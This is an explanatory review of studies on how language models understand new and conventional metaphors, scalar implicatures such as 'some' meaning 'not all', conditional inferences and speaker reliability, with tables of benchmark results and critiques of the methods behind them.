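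Most tests cover only one or two of these steps. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the first by asking seven models whether sentences contained a metaphor. Every sentence did, but GPT-4 recognized only 35% of them as metaphorical and GPT-4o 29%. The researchers then replaced the metaphorical word with a related word that was the wrong part of speech, changing "The council appealed by case stated" to "The council complainant by case stated". GPT-4's score rose to 44% and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 29% to 46%, so the models seem to have taken odd grammar as a sign of metaphor. The altered set had fewer than half as many sentences, which may explain part of the rise. The low starting scores are also weaker evidence of failure than they seem, since few readers would notice a metaphor in "appealed"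 either.

### New and conventional metaphors

Faint metaphors like that one are common in ordinary language. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) explains them with conceptual metaphor theory, which holds that people understand an abstract domain, such as argument, through a more concrete one, such as war. In this view, phrases like "attack an argument" express a mapping that already exists in thought.

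*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) uses "attack an argument" as an example of a conventional metaphor. Dictionaries already list that sense of "attack", so a reader or a model can remember it. "The arrested water shone and danced" has no stored meaning, so a reader has to work out what water could share with someone under arrest. According to Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner's career of metaphor theory (2005), people understand a new metaphor by matching up the structure of its source and target. Once the metaphor becomes conventional, they treat the source as the name of a category that includes the target.

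Bob's remark is somewhere in between. Calling investors squirrels is unusual, but English already has the verb "to squirrel away". A model could get from "squirrels" to "saving" through that verb, without comparing investors with squirrels.

New metaphors are rare in ordinary text and hard to define. In a standard collection of English fiction, news, academic prose and conversation, annotators marked 15,155 nouns, verbs and other content words as metaphorical. When other people rated these for novelty on a scale from −1 to 1, only 353 passed the 0.5 cut-off for counting as new. In one sentence, "danced" scored 0.516 and counted as new, while "arrested" scored 0.417 and counted as conventional.

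Momen and colleagues tested whether language models register the difference, using 16 versions of three families of models. They measured surprisal, which is

surprisal = −log p(word given its context)

With natural logarithms, a word with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. The correlation between surprisal and the novelty ratings was highest, at 0.50, for the smallest GPT-2 model after it was given the rest of the sentence. In a random pair of one new and one conventional metaphor, the new one had the higher surprisal for this model about 84% of the time.

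Larger models matched the ratings less well on this natural text. They did better on constructed sentences that used the same word once in a conventional metaphor and once in a new one. Momen and colleagues suspect that word frequency explains the contrast, because rare words tend to get high novelty ratings and larger models' responses to rare words are less like people's. The constructed sentences keep the word the same, so they are better evidence that larger models respond to novelty itself. But nonsense is also surprising, and in earlier work BERT did not clearly separate new metaphors from nonsense.

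### Inference tests and word overlap

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) reports the broadest test of whether models draw the right conclusion from a metaphor. Each item has two sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "He absorbed the costs for the accident" implies that he paid for them, but not that he absorbed the sunlight afterwards.

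They used five existing collections of such pairs. For four of them, people or models had written pairs to fit, often by changing only a word or two:

- **Figurative-NLI:** its creators replaced verbs, so "The company released him" goes with "The company fired him" and "The company hired him".
- **IMPLI:** annotators rewrote metaphorical sentences in literal terms, then wrote similar sentences that do not follow.
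- **FLUTE:** GPT-3 drafted the literal sentences and annotators corrected them.
- **Fig-QA:** crowd workers wrote pairs of opposed metaphors, such as a girl with the flightiness of a sparrow and one with the flightiness of a rock.

The fifth, Meta4XNLI, takes its sentences from general inference tests, and annotators marked the metaphors later. In one item, the model must decide whether "The Great Depression hit California hard" implies that the state's economy has always thrived.

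The seven models were open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Mistral families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Two prompts asked for the label "entailment" or "other", and two asked for yes or no. Each came with and without a pair of worked examples. The fifth prompt told the model it was an expert linguist and explained the task more fully. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri call this prompt chain-of-thought, but they limited every reply to five tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models had no room to write out their reasoning. This prompt still gave the best results. Without examples, several of the smaller models were close to guessing.

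The researchers then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally. If metaphor were the main difficulty, this should have raised scores. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the best model, with the fifth prompt. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other, so a lower number means more overlap.

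| Collection (pairs) | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, literal rewrite | Edit distance, original | Edit distance, rewrite | Tokens per sentence, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI (613) | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 | 7.3 |
| IMPLI (668) | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 | 9.1 |
| Meta4XNLI (598) | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 | 16.0 |
| FLUTE (248) | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 | 8.7 |
| Fig-QA (2,188) | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 | 7.0 |

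The model did worse on the literal version of every collection, with a simple average of 90.7% on the originals and 86.4% on the literal versions. (The paper gives 92.11% and 85.85%, which match these results only if Fig-QA is left out of the first average and Meta4XNLI out of the second.) Accuracy fell most on Figurative-NLI and IMPLI, where rewriting had most reduced the similarity between paired sentences. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect the models' performance more than metaphor does, and that surface features, examples in the prompt and general linguistic knowledge account for any apparent understanding.

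Word overlap could be misleading. Suppose, for example, that a program answers "yes" whenever the second sentence shares most of its words with "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts".

| Second sentence | Does it follow? | Words shared | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investors are savers collecting money. | Yes | 4 of 6 | Yes (right) |
| The investors are thieves collecting money. | No | 4 of 6 | Yes (wrong) |
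| These people put something aside for hard times. | Yes | 0 of 8 | No (wrong) |
| Most shareholders live in trees. | No | 0 of 5 | No (right) |

The program is right half the time, but never for the right reason. It would get every answer right on a test made only of sentences like the top and bottom ones.

The models in the study must have used more than word overlap, though. Figurative-NLI pairs the same sentence with one containing "fired" and another containing "hired". Both overlap with it almost equally, so the program would say yes to both. High overlap reduces the task to one question, whether releasing an employee is more like firing or hiring. Answering it takes knowledge of a conventional sense of "release", but hardly any comparison between two domains.

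The evidence for overlap and length is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest score. The model got 90.5% of Meta4XNLI right, even though it has the longest sentences and by far the least overlap. Some of the rewrites were also faulty. One changed "muse" to "model", and Qwen2.5-72B lost a point for correctly denying that a fashion model must be a muse. Nobody checked all the rewrites by hand, so faulty items may account for a good part of the drop.

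The detailed results for Fig-QA also suggest the opposite. All four small models did better on its literal version, even though the rewriting had reduced the overlap. Gemma 3 4B rose from 70.9% to 78.2% and Llama 3 8B from 76.2% to 81.6%. All three large models did worse. So creative metaphors apparently did cause trouble for small models, and the larger ones had largely overcome the difficulty.

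### Explaining a metaphor freely

An open-ended question avoids the overlap problem because there is no second sentence to compare. Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, asked GPT-4 and 39 psychology students to interpret 55 metaphors from Serbian poems in English translation, such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre". The instructions called them "expressions" to avoid hinting that they were metaphors. Three raters, unaware that a machine had written some of the answers, gave an interpretation two points if it carried apt properties from the source to the target, one if the properties were less fitting, and none if it made no comparison. They rated GPT-4's interpretations higher than the students'.

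The researchers checked whether GPT-4 had seen the metaphors before. It could not fill in the missing lines of the 14 poems it had offered to analyse. A web search found 19 of the 55 English translations online, so they included online availability in their statistical analysis. They also reversed each metaphor. Given "A wild, unbridled horse is a waterfall", GPT-4 wrote about the horse's raw beauty instead of the power of the water, so it distinguished target from source. Hu and colleagues found that scrambling the words hurt the models' accuracy on metaphor, which also suggests that models take into account which thing is compared to which.

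This is the best evidence here that a model can interpret new metaphors, but the scoring may have been generous. GPT-4 explained the cemetery as a "melancholic stage" for "the final acts of life" and the radiance of love as a "glowing warmth". Both answers extend the metaphor gracefully but name few plain properties. Students working for course credit may also have put little effort into their phrasing.

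Ye and colleagues also collected free explanations of metaphors from Fig-QA and looked for cases where a model had picked the wrong property. For example, "The computer is a turtle" should suggest slowness, not long life. They used software to represent sentences as points in space, then measured how far each explanation was from the plane through two human interpretations and a literal paraphrase. On average, GPT-4o's explanations were closest and Llama 3.1 8B's were furthest. In one metaphor, some monks had "the honor of a lawyer", meaning very little. A model wrote that they had the privilege of legal representation, connecting lawyers with law instead of with the stereotype that they are dishonourable.

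This drift seems to have been occasional, judging by the figures from Ye and colleagues, though they call it systematic. For o3-mini, half of the distances were below about 0.10, and one in twenty was above 0.73. One student rated a small sample from the two extremes on a three-point scale and found the near explanations almost always correct. They averaged 1.96, compared with 0.84 for the distant ones.

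In another experiment, the models suggested twenty literal replacements for a metaphorical word, once with its sentence and once without. The two lists usually shared a word, and DeepSeek-R1's lists did so for more than half of the newer metaphors. This overlap is weak evidence that models ignore context, because a person might also suggest "saver" for "squirrel" with or without the sentence, and a match is easy with twenty guesses.

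Language models may be weak at interpreting sensory metaphors. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a study in which people and ChatGPT explained colour metaphors. ChatGPT could explain "pink party" but failed more often than people did on new phrases such as "the meeting made him burgundy". It also referred to bodily experience less often than people did.

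### Tracing metaphor inside the network

Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, looked for the point inside a model where a sentence starts to count as metaphorical. They tested seven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on short sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". Using a method called activation patching, they saved a model's internal activity at one word and one layer while it read one sentence, then pasted it into the same place while the model read the other. If the answer moves from "literal" towards "metaphoric", that place holds information the model uses.

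The influential places included the word that differed and the last position before the answer, as expected, but the full stop at the end of the sentence also mattered a great deal. Activity there fell into fairly separate groups for literal and metaphorical sentences. When the researchers shifted the activity along the line between the two group averages, they corrected 54% to 88% of the answers a model had got wrong, depending on the model. This shows that the activity affects the answer, but the method can't help a model that is unsure, because the researchers already knew which way to shift it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction learned from nouns also worked on adjectives.

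Pushing could also change the models' explanations. Llama 3.1 8B normally explained "icy", describing a pavement, as extremely cold and slippery, but after the push it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". Across the seven models, pushing turned 26% to 52% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones.

These results concern noticing, the first of the four steps. "Unfriendly" is already a dictionary sense of "icy", so the push may only have switched between two stored meanings. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* similarly found components that favour an idiom's figurative reading. Choosing which properties of squirrels apply to investors would take more than switching between stored meanings.

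In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) compared how five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to one with 20 billion parameters, process metaphorical and literal language. The two sentences in each of their 25 pairs share a word, as in "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". The researchers followed how the model's representation of that word changed from layer to layer and separated the quick changes from those that built up over many layers. They used entropy to measure how evenly the changes were spread across these speeds.

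The spread was wider for metaphors in all five models, in a stretch of the early to middle layers. In GPT-2 Medium the difference was only about 0.02, on values between 2.2 and 3.1. The difference did not appear between simple and complicated literal sentences, though that check used just ten pairs. In a further test on GPT-2 Medium alone, using 200 pairs from natural text, where most metaphors are conventional, the effect was about half as large (0.17 standard deviations against 0.34).

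Chakrabarti and colleagues take this to mean that less familiar metaphors need more coordinated processing. But "crushed her hopes" is itself a stock phrase, and the natural sentences differed in many other words, which would add noise and shrink the effect. The measure also only correlates with metaphor, and the researchers leave for later work whether a model needs this activity to understand one.

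### Evidence that could settle the question

GPT-4's readings of Serbian poetry and the large models' steady scores on Fig-QA make it likely that good models can interpret many new metaphors. None of these studies include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better still. The evidence on surface features shows that many inference tests are too easy to prove this ability, but it does not show that the models lack it.

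Existing tests also rarely reach the fourth step. Hu and colleagues found that people and models lost little accuracy on metaphors when the story was missing, so those items hardly require fitting the metaphor to a conversation. A better test would keep Bob's sentence the same and change the story before it. In one story, the firm has built up reserves for a bad year. In another, its investors have put money into dozens of accounts and can't remember where half of it is. The squirrels are prudent in the first story and forgetful in the second. A model that relies on the phrase "squirrel away" would answer "they are saving" both times.

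The answer options would need to vary overlap and truth separately, as in the table of second sentences above. If accuracy stayed the same whether the right answer shared four words with Bob's remark or none, overlap could not explain the model's accuracy. Replacing the metaphor in each item with a plain literal sentence would show whether a model had trouble with the inference itself. People would have to check those sentences, since automatic rewriting changed the meaning of some items in Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's study. Free-form explanations would also help if raters required the property in plain words and gave no credit for a more elegant metaphor.

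Researchers could then look for the property inside the model by copying its internal activity from the forgetful story into the prudent one and checking whether the explanation changes from saving to losing track. They could also switch off components, as *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) did with idioms. If switching off some components impaired the model's reading of new metaphors but not of familiar ones like "attack an argument", that would be good evidence that models work out new metaphors by some process other than retrieving a stored meaning.

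## Implied answers, "some but not all", and when an inference should be dropped

Many implied meanings involve no figure of speech. Esther asks her friend Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies, "I have to work." He mentions only his job, but Esther understands that he isn't coming. She assumes he is answering her question and knows that people can't be at work and a party at the same time. If she had asked why he was ironing a shirt, the same reply would imply nothing about a party.

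Other implicatures depend more on the choice of word. "Some students passed" literally means that at least one did, so it remains true if all of them did. Listeners usually conclude that not all passed, because a speaker who knew that everyone had passed could just as easily have said "all". Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger, as do "or" and "and", or "good" and "excellent". Like Grice's other implicatures, it can be cancelled, so a speaker can say "Some students passed; in fact, all of them did" without contradiction. "Some students passed; in fact, none did" is a contradiction because it denies the literal meaning.

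A good listener has to draw such an inference when the context supports it, avoid it otherwise, and drop it when new information counts against it. If Juan adds "but I finish at six", Esther should expect him after all. A model that always takes "I have to work" as a refusal would miss these exceptions, yet it would score well on most tests.

### How "some" comes to mean "not all"

The Rational Speech Act model turns this reasoning into a calculation with three parts:

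- **A literal listener** takes the words at face value and considers every situation in which they are true.
- **A speaker** knows the situation and prefers words that would lead the literal listener to it.
- **A pragmatic listener** hears the words and works out which situation would most likely have made that speaker choose them.

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a simple version in which all words take the same effort to say. The listener's prior is the probability of a situation before anyone speaks. ∝ means "proportional to".

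literal listener: L₀(situation | words) ∝ prior(situation) if the words are true there, otherwise 0

speaker: S₁(words | situation) = L₀(situation | words) ÷ the sum of L₀(situation | alternative) over all the available words

pragmatic listener: L₁(situation | words) ∝ S₁(words | situation) × prior(situation)

Suppose that either all the students passed or only some did, that both cases are equally likely, and that the speaker can say only "some passed" or "all passed".

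| | "Some passed" | "All passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener: probability that not all passed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Literal listener: probability that all passed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Speaker's choice if not all passed | 1 | 0 |
| Speaker's choice if all passed | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The 1/3 in the last row is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1). A speaker who knows that everyone passed says "some" only a third of the time, while one who knows that someone failed always says it. When the pragmatic listener hears "some", the probability that not all passed is therefore

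(1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5) = 0.75

The inference raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75, which leaves the conclusion uncertain. The model has a setting for how strongly the speaker prefers informative words. Raising this setting from 1, the value used here, to 2 increases the probability to 0.83.

The answer depends on at least two things besides the word itself, the listener's priors and what the speaker knows. If everyone passes in nine classes out of ten, the listener starts with a probability of 0.1 that not all passed, and the same calculation raises it only to 0.19. Now suppose the speaker is a teacher who has marked half of the papers and found passes among them. She does not know enough to say "all", so she says "some" whether or not anybody failed. Her word gives the listener no evidence either way, and a listener who began at 0.5 stays there. If that listener thinks there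 is an even chance that she has finished marking, the probability rises to 0.6.

*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that a purely literal listener has no useful place in Grice's account, and that the model's speaker is naive because she plans her words for such a listener. This is a reasonable criticism of the model as a description of how people talk. But the inference from "some" to "not all" doesn't need a literal listener. It only requires that informed speakers say "some" less often when "all" is true than when it is false.

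### Drawing the inference

Early language models struggled even with replies like Juan's. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 indirect answers. They put each exchange into a sentence that ended with either "which means yes" or "which means no", counted a model as correct if it gave the right ending the higher probability, and averaged the results over six wordings. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available, they asked for a yes or no instead. Twenty people also answered a quarter of the items each.

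The study compared models to find which kind of training helped. Base models have only learned to predict the next word in large amounts of text. The other models were trained further, some on conversations and the rest on tasks paired with instructions, which is called instruction tuning. In one variety of instruction tuning, a whole dataset shares one instruction, and in another each example has its own. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 50% for guessing.

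| Model | Further training | No worked example | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | None | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere (52 billion) | None | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| BlenderBot | Conversations | 53.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Flan-T5 | One instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| Cohere-command (52 billion) | One instruction per example | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
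| ChatGPT | One instruction per example | 72.1 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4 | One instruction per example | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| People | | 86.2 | | |

Ruis and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning with a separate instruction for each example produces much better pragmatic understanding than the other training methods they tested. GPT-4 reached the human level when they also asked it to reason step by step. Training on conversation did not help BlenderBot understand indirect answers.

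However, OpenAI had not published the size of its tuned models or exactly how it trained them, so something other than tuning may explain their lead. Cohere's two models are a fairer comparison because they are the same size. Without a worked example, the tuned one was less than two points better, which is well within the variation between wordings. With one example, it was almost ten points better. Tuning therefore seems to have mainly helped this model learn from an example what the question was asking for.

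The best models soon became reliable on textbook cases. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 36 short items. Both got every item with "some", "all" or a number right. They did worst on roundabout phrases such as "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", which suggests that she didn't paint it. Twenty people averaged 92.1% over all the items, against 86.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 80.6% for Gemini. With so few items, GPT-4o-mini was only about two answers behind, and Kang grants that the sentence about Carolyn has other plausible readings. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests using only "some" and "all" may overestimate models, because success with those words may not extend to others, and recommends testing many such word scales.

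Real conversation is harder. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that cancels it. In one, Bo offers to help, and Aya says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could do it. She then adds that Cai must have got around to it by now. Professional linguists checked the items, and five people rated how likely the implied meaning was, with or without the follow-up. Models judged whether the interpretation was true or false. The table shows how often models accepted the implied meaning before the follow-up.

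| Source of the implicature | Items | People | GPT-5.4, reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" in telephone conversations | 46 | 100% | 83% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Newspaper articles | 31 | 90% | 84% | 94% | 87% | 90% |
| Written two-line dialogues | 144 | 91% | 81% | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Other remarks in telephone conversations | 50 | 78% | 44% | 60% | 70% | 78% |

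Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues report that, of the largest models they compared, only Llama 3.3 70B beat chance on the last row. Yet two of the smallest models did better than all of these, and Qwen 3 4B scored as well as people. The ranking probably reflects how readily each model answers "true", which is always the correct answer in this part of the test.

A control experiment supports this reading. When the researchers removed the conversation and asked only whether the interpretation was true, Gemma 3 4B accepted 92% of the interpretations in the last row, more than it accepted after seeing the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B accepted every "some, but not all" interpretation without seeing the remark that contained "some". People may have similar expectations, since few things are true of all places or all music. But a model that accepts an interpretation without the conversation doesn't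 need to infer it from the conversation.

The human figures also use a different threshold. The researchers counted people as accepting the implied meaning if the average rating, adjusted for each rater's personal scale, was above zero, whereas a model had to assign "true" a higher probability than "false". GPT-5.4's 44% is therefore good evidence that it hesitates over loose conversational hints, but weaker evidence that it can't understand them. One of the hints is "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the speakers play golf near home.

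### Drawing it only when the context licenses it

Even "some" does not always imply "not all". As *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) explains, the inference depends on the question the speaker is addressing. "Some students passed" suggests that others failed if someone asked whether everyone passed. If the question was whether the exam was impossible, one pass is enough to answer it, so the listener can infer little about the other students.

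Conditional sentences give a sharper test because sentences with the same grammar can imply different things. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" implies that you won't get the money unless you mow the lawn. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" doesn't imply that there is no pizza if you aren't hungry. Linguists call the second kind biscuit conditionals. Neither conclusion follows from logic alone, since "if p, then q" leaves q open when p is false.

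In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 313 people with 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, but the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money, and the expected answer is no. In another, John is not hungry and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." The question is whether there is pizza in the oven, and the expected answer is yes.

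| | Money only if the lawn is mowed | Pizza whether or not John is hungry |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Models matched people on control items in which the "if" part was true, so they could follow the stories. On the critical items they fell into two main patterns. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the logical meaning and drew neither inference. Eight, including Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2, read every "if" as "only if", so they concluded that there was no pizza. Falcon 7B tended to answer yes to everything. Language made little difference to the models' accuracy, and it didn't matter whether a model was open or closed, or built for reasoning.

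Morosi and colleagues propose that models have a "decontextualization bias", a tendency to rely on the form or literal meaning of a sentence without fully using the context. They trace it to models' lack of grounding in real situations. The label fits the twelve logical models well, since they failed to draw the inference. The "only if" models did the opposite and added an inference to a sentence that doesn't support it. Both groups followed a fixed rule, but they erred in opposite directions, so remedies for one fault could worsen the other. Arai and Ren's models, which found insults in offers of help, had a problem like that of the "only if" models.

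The low scores also depend on how the question is worded. "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got €50?" could easily sound like a logic exercise. The best answer would then be that nobody can tell, which earns no credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that it often answered this way, since it would be very strange for a model to really believe in the money but not the pizza. People didn't always take the question as intended either, and only 57% of their answers gave the pizza reading, perhaps because Mary has little reason to mention pizza for someone who isn't hungry. Morosi and colleagues ran the tests in October and November 2025, so they don't cover later models.

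### Withdrawing an inference

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues measured withdrawal by checking whether a model's probability for the implied meaning fell after the cancelling remark. They also counted how often a model first accepted the implied meaning and then became less sure of it. The table converts their percentages for the 50 telephone remarks without "some" into numbers of items.

| | Accepted the implied meaning | Accepted it, then became less sure |
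|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 36 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 22 | 17 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 21 | 20 |

The paper stresses the gap between models and people in the second column. For the reasoning models, most of that gap arose because they drew fewer inferences in the first place. Qwen 3 32B drew 21 inferences, about half as many as people, but weakened 20 of them after cancellation. Llama 3.3 70B did poorly at both steps, missing nine inferences that people drew and failing to weaken 12 of the 30 it did draw. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a fall from 99% to 98% as withdrawal even though the model still strongly favors the implied meaning.

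Another problem with GPT-5.4's figures is that the researchers estimated its probabilities from ten answers per question. If all ten answers were "false" before the cancelling remark, the estimated probability of "true" could not fall, and the model failed the item. This may explain why the probability fell on only 36% of these items when GPT-5.4 reasoned, against 84% for Qwen 3 32B, whose probabilities the researchers could read directly. Similarly, after a remark that supported the implied meaning, the probability rose in only 32% of cases for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, but it could not have risen where all ten answers were already "true".

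When the researchers replaced the hints with open denials, such as "to be clear, I'm not saying that you could help", the models' accuracy on the telephone items rose but stayed below 100%. Some of the errors may therefore come from difficulty with negation.

#### Reasoning that removes an inference

In the same data, reasoning made both GPT models less likely to read "some" as "not all", with the rate falling from 80% to 67% for GPT-5.2 and from 89% to 83% for GPT-5.4. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect directly in *Entertain, then Cancel*, using 40 open and seven closed models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often control how many. The researchers varied only the amount of reasoning within each model. In a typical item, the model reads "Some boys play" and must say whether the speaker believes that not all boys play.

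With full reasoning, Qwen3-8B read "some" as "not all" 28 percentage points less often than without it, and Qwen3-32B did so 51 points less often. For "or", which usually implies "not both", the drops were 36 and 47 points. GPT-5 chose the implied readings of both words about 20 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. Of the 40 open models, 30 became more literal about "some", "or" or both, and four became less literal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, read "some" as "not all" nine points more often with reasoning switched on.

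To find out when the change happens, Kou and colleagues cut off models' reasoning at various points and made them answer immediately. Models tended to accept "not all" early in their reasoning and reject it later. With only 128 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37 points more often than with no reasoning. With 1,024 tokens, it did so 22 points less often. Taking the answer from the first 128 tokens restored the inference in two small models without making them worse at literal questions.

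So these models draw the inference and then withdraw it, although the speaker has said nothing to cancel it. Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. In the calculation about the students, "some" raised the probability of "not all" only to 0.75, and to less than that if the speaker might not know everything. A model is therefore right not to treat the inference as certain, but if it ignores the inference altogether, it loses information about why the speaker chose the word.

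Reasoning helped, however, with implicatures that depend on the situation. Qwen3-8B improved by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on the Fig-QA metaphors. For Juan's reply, the extra steps can bring in a relevant fact about Friday evenings, but a sentence without context, like "Some boys play", leaves little to reason about except the strict meaning of "some".

#### Learning whom to trust

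People also withdraw inferences after experience with a particular speaker. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) used a game to test whether models do the same. A model receives instructions for stacking coloured blocks, some of which leave out a colour or a number. After "stack three blue blocks", the instruction "then stack two blocks to the left" suggests that those two should also be blue. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a detail only when this kind of inference is correct. The other, Literal Lisa, is reliable about what she says outright, but the inference is wrong for eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. The model sees the intended structure after every turn, so it can learn how the speakers differ.

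GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all built the right structure more than 95% of the time when an instruction was complete, whoever gave it. They also made the expected inference with Pia in 89% to 98% of cases without being told to. When the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less sure about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. People showed a larger difference than any of the models.

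In a second experiment, a model could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question deducted 5. Asking and then getting the structure right therefore earns 5 points. A guess with probability p of being right earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average, which is less than 5 when p is below 0.75, so asking is worthwhile only then. A model that knew both speakers would never question Pia and would ask about all 12 of Lisa's incomplete instructions.

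| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

With perfect building, the best strategy would earn 340 points over the 40 instructions. Asking about every incomplete instruction would earn 280, and never asking would earn 240. Gemini and Claude guarded against errors with Lisa by asking questions, but they also asked Pia unnecessary ones. GPT-5.1 had the largest shift in confidence, yet it asked Lisa nothing. It had detected that the inference was unsafe but still acted on it. Claude's ratings hardly differed between the speakers, which suggests that it failed earlier, at detecting the problem.

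The models correctly distrusted Lisa, but when the researchers asked them to compare the two speakers, they said that she left out information more often, although both did so equally often. The price of a question also affected how often the models asked. In a trial run with free questions, they asked about almost every incomplete instruction. In an earlier study with the same instructions, half of the human participants typed at least one question, although nobody answered the questions. Those participants asked about 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's.

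### From understanding to speaking

When a user asked GPT-3 "Have you seen my phone?", it replied that it had (Ruis and colleagues). A helpful person would have said where the phone was. A model that can choose the right interpretation from a list may still reply unsuitably. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared 14 models' performance as judges of other answers with their performance as speakers producing their own. Its tasks concern assumptions and logical deduction, so the results apply to implicature only by analogy.

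One task uses questions that contain a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" A good speaker points out that France has no king. On one set of political questions, Mistral-7B corrected the false assumption only 2% of the time, but it judged more than 30% of the answers correctly. Judging was easier partly because the prompt stated the false assumption, whereas a speaker had to notice it. Many of the open models were also better judges than speakers on the other tasks. By contrast, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose correctly between words such as "a" and "the", but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. For most models and tasks, judging an item correctly did not reliably predict answering it correctly.

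*On the Same Wavelength?* tests models as both speakers and listeners in a party game. The speaker sees a number on a scale between two opposites and gives a short clue, and the listener guesses the number. For 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one person gave the clue "early winter", and other people guessed 76 on average. The study used 100 such problems and more than 700 people. As listeners, the largest models came about as close to the target as people did, and the guesses of the best model in each family had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. The models' guesses were much less spread out than those of the 40 people who answered each problem. This doesn't prove that the models were overconfident, because the human spread also includes differences between people.

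Adding the Rational Speech Act calculation hardly improved the large models as listeners, possibly because they already considered what else the speaker could have said. It helped them much more as speakers. A model proposed 32 clues, estimated where a listener would place each one, and favoured those that led back to the target. When people guessed from Qwen3 32B's clues, they missed the target by 15.5 points on average. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 14.2, and adding the calculation to the reasoning reduced it to 11.6. People's own clues were still better, with an average miss of 9.0. When Qwen3 32B guessed instead, its clues appeared better than people's, with a miss of 6.8 points compared with 9.9.

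## Idioms, dialects and cultural knowledge

Esther could work out that Juan would miss her party because she knew that people can't be in two places at once. That kind of knowledge doesn't help a foreign guest in a Tamil home who gets up to leave and hears the host say, "Wet your hands and go." The host is warmly inviting the guest to stay and eat, though the words sound like advice about hygiene. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on this line in *VakyArth*, and none understood it.

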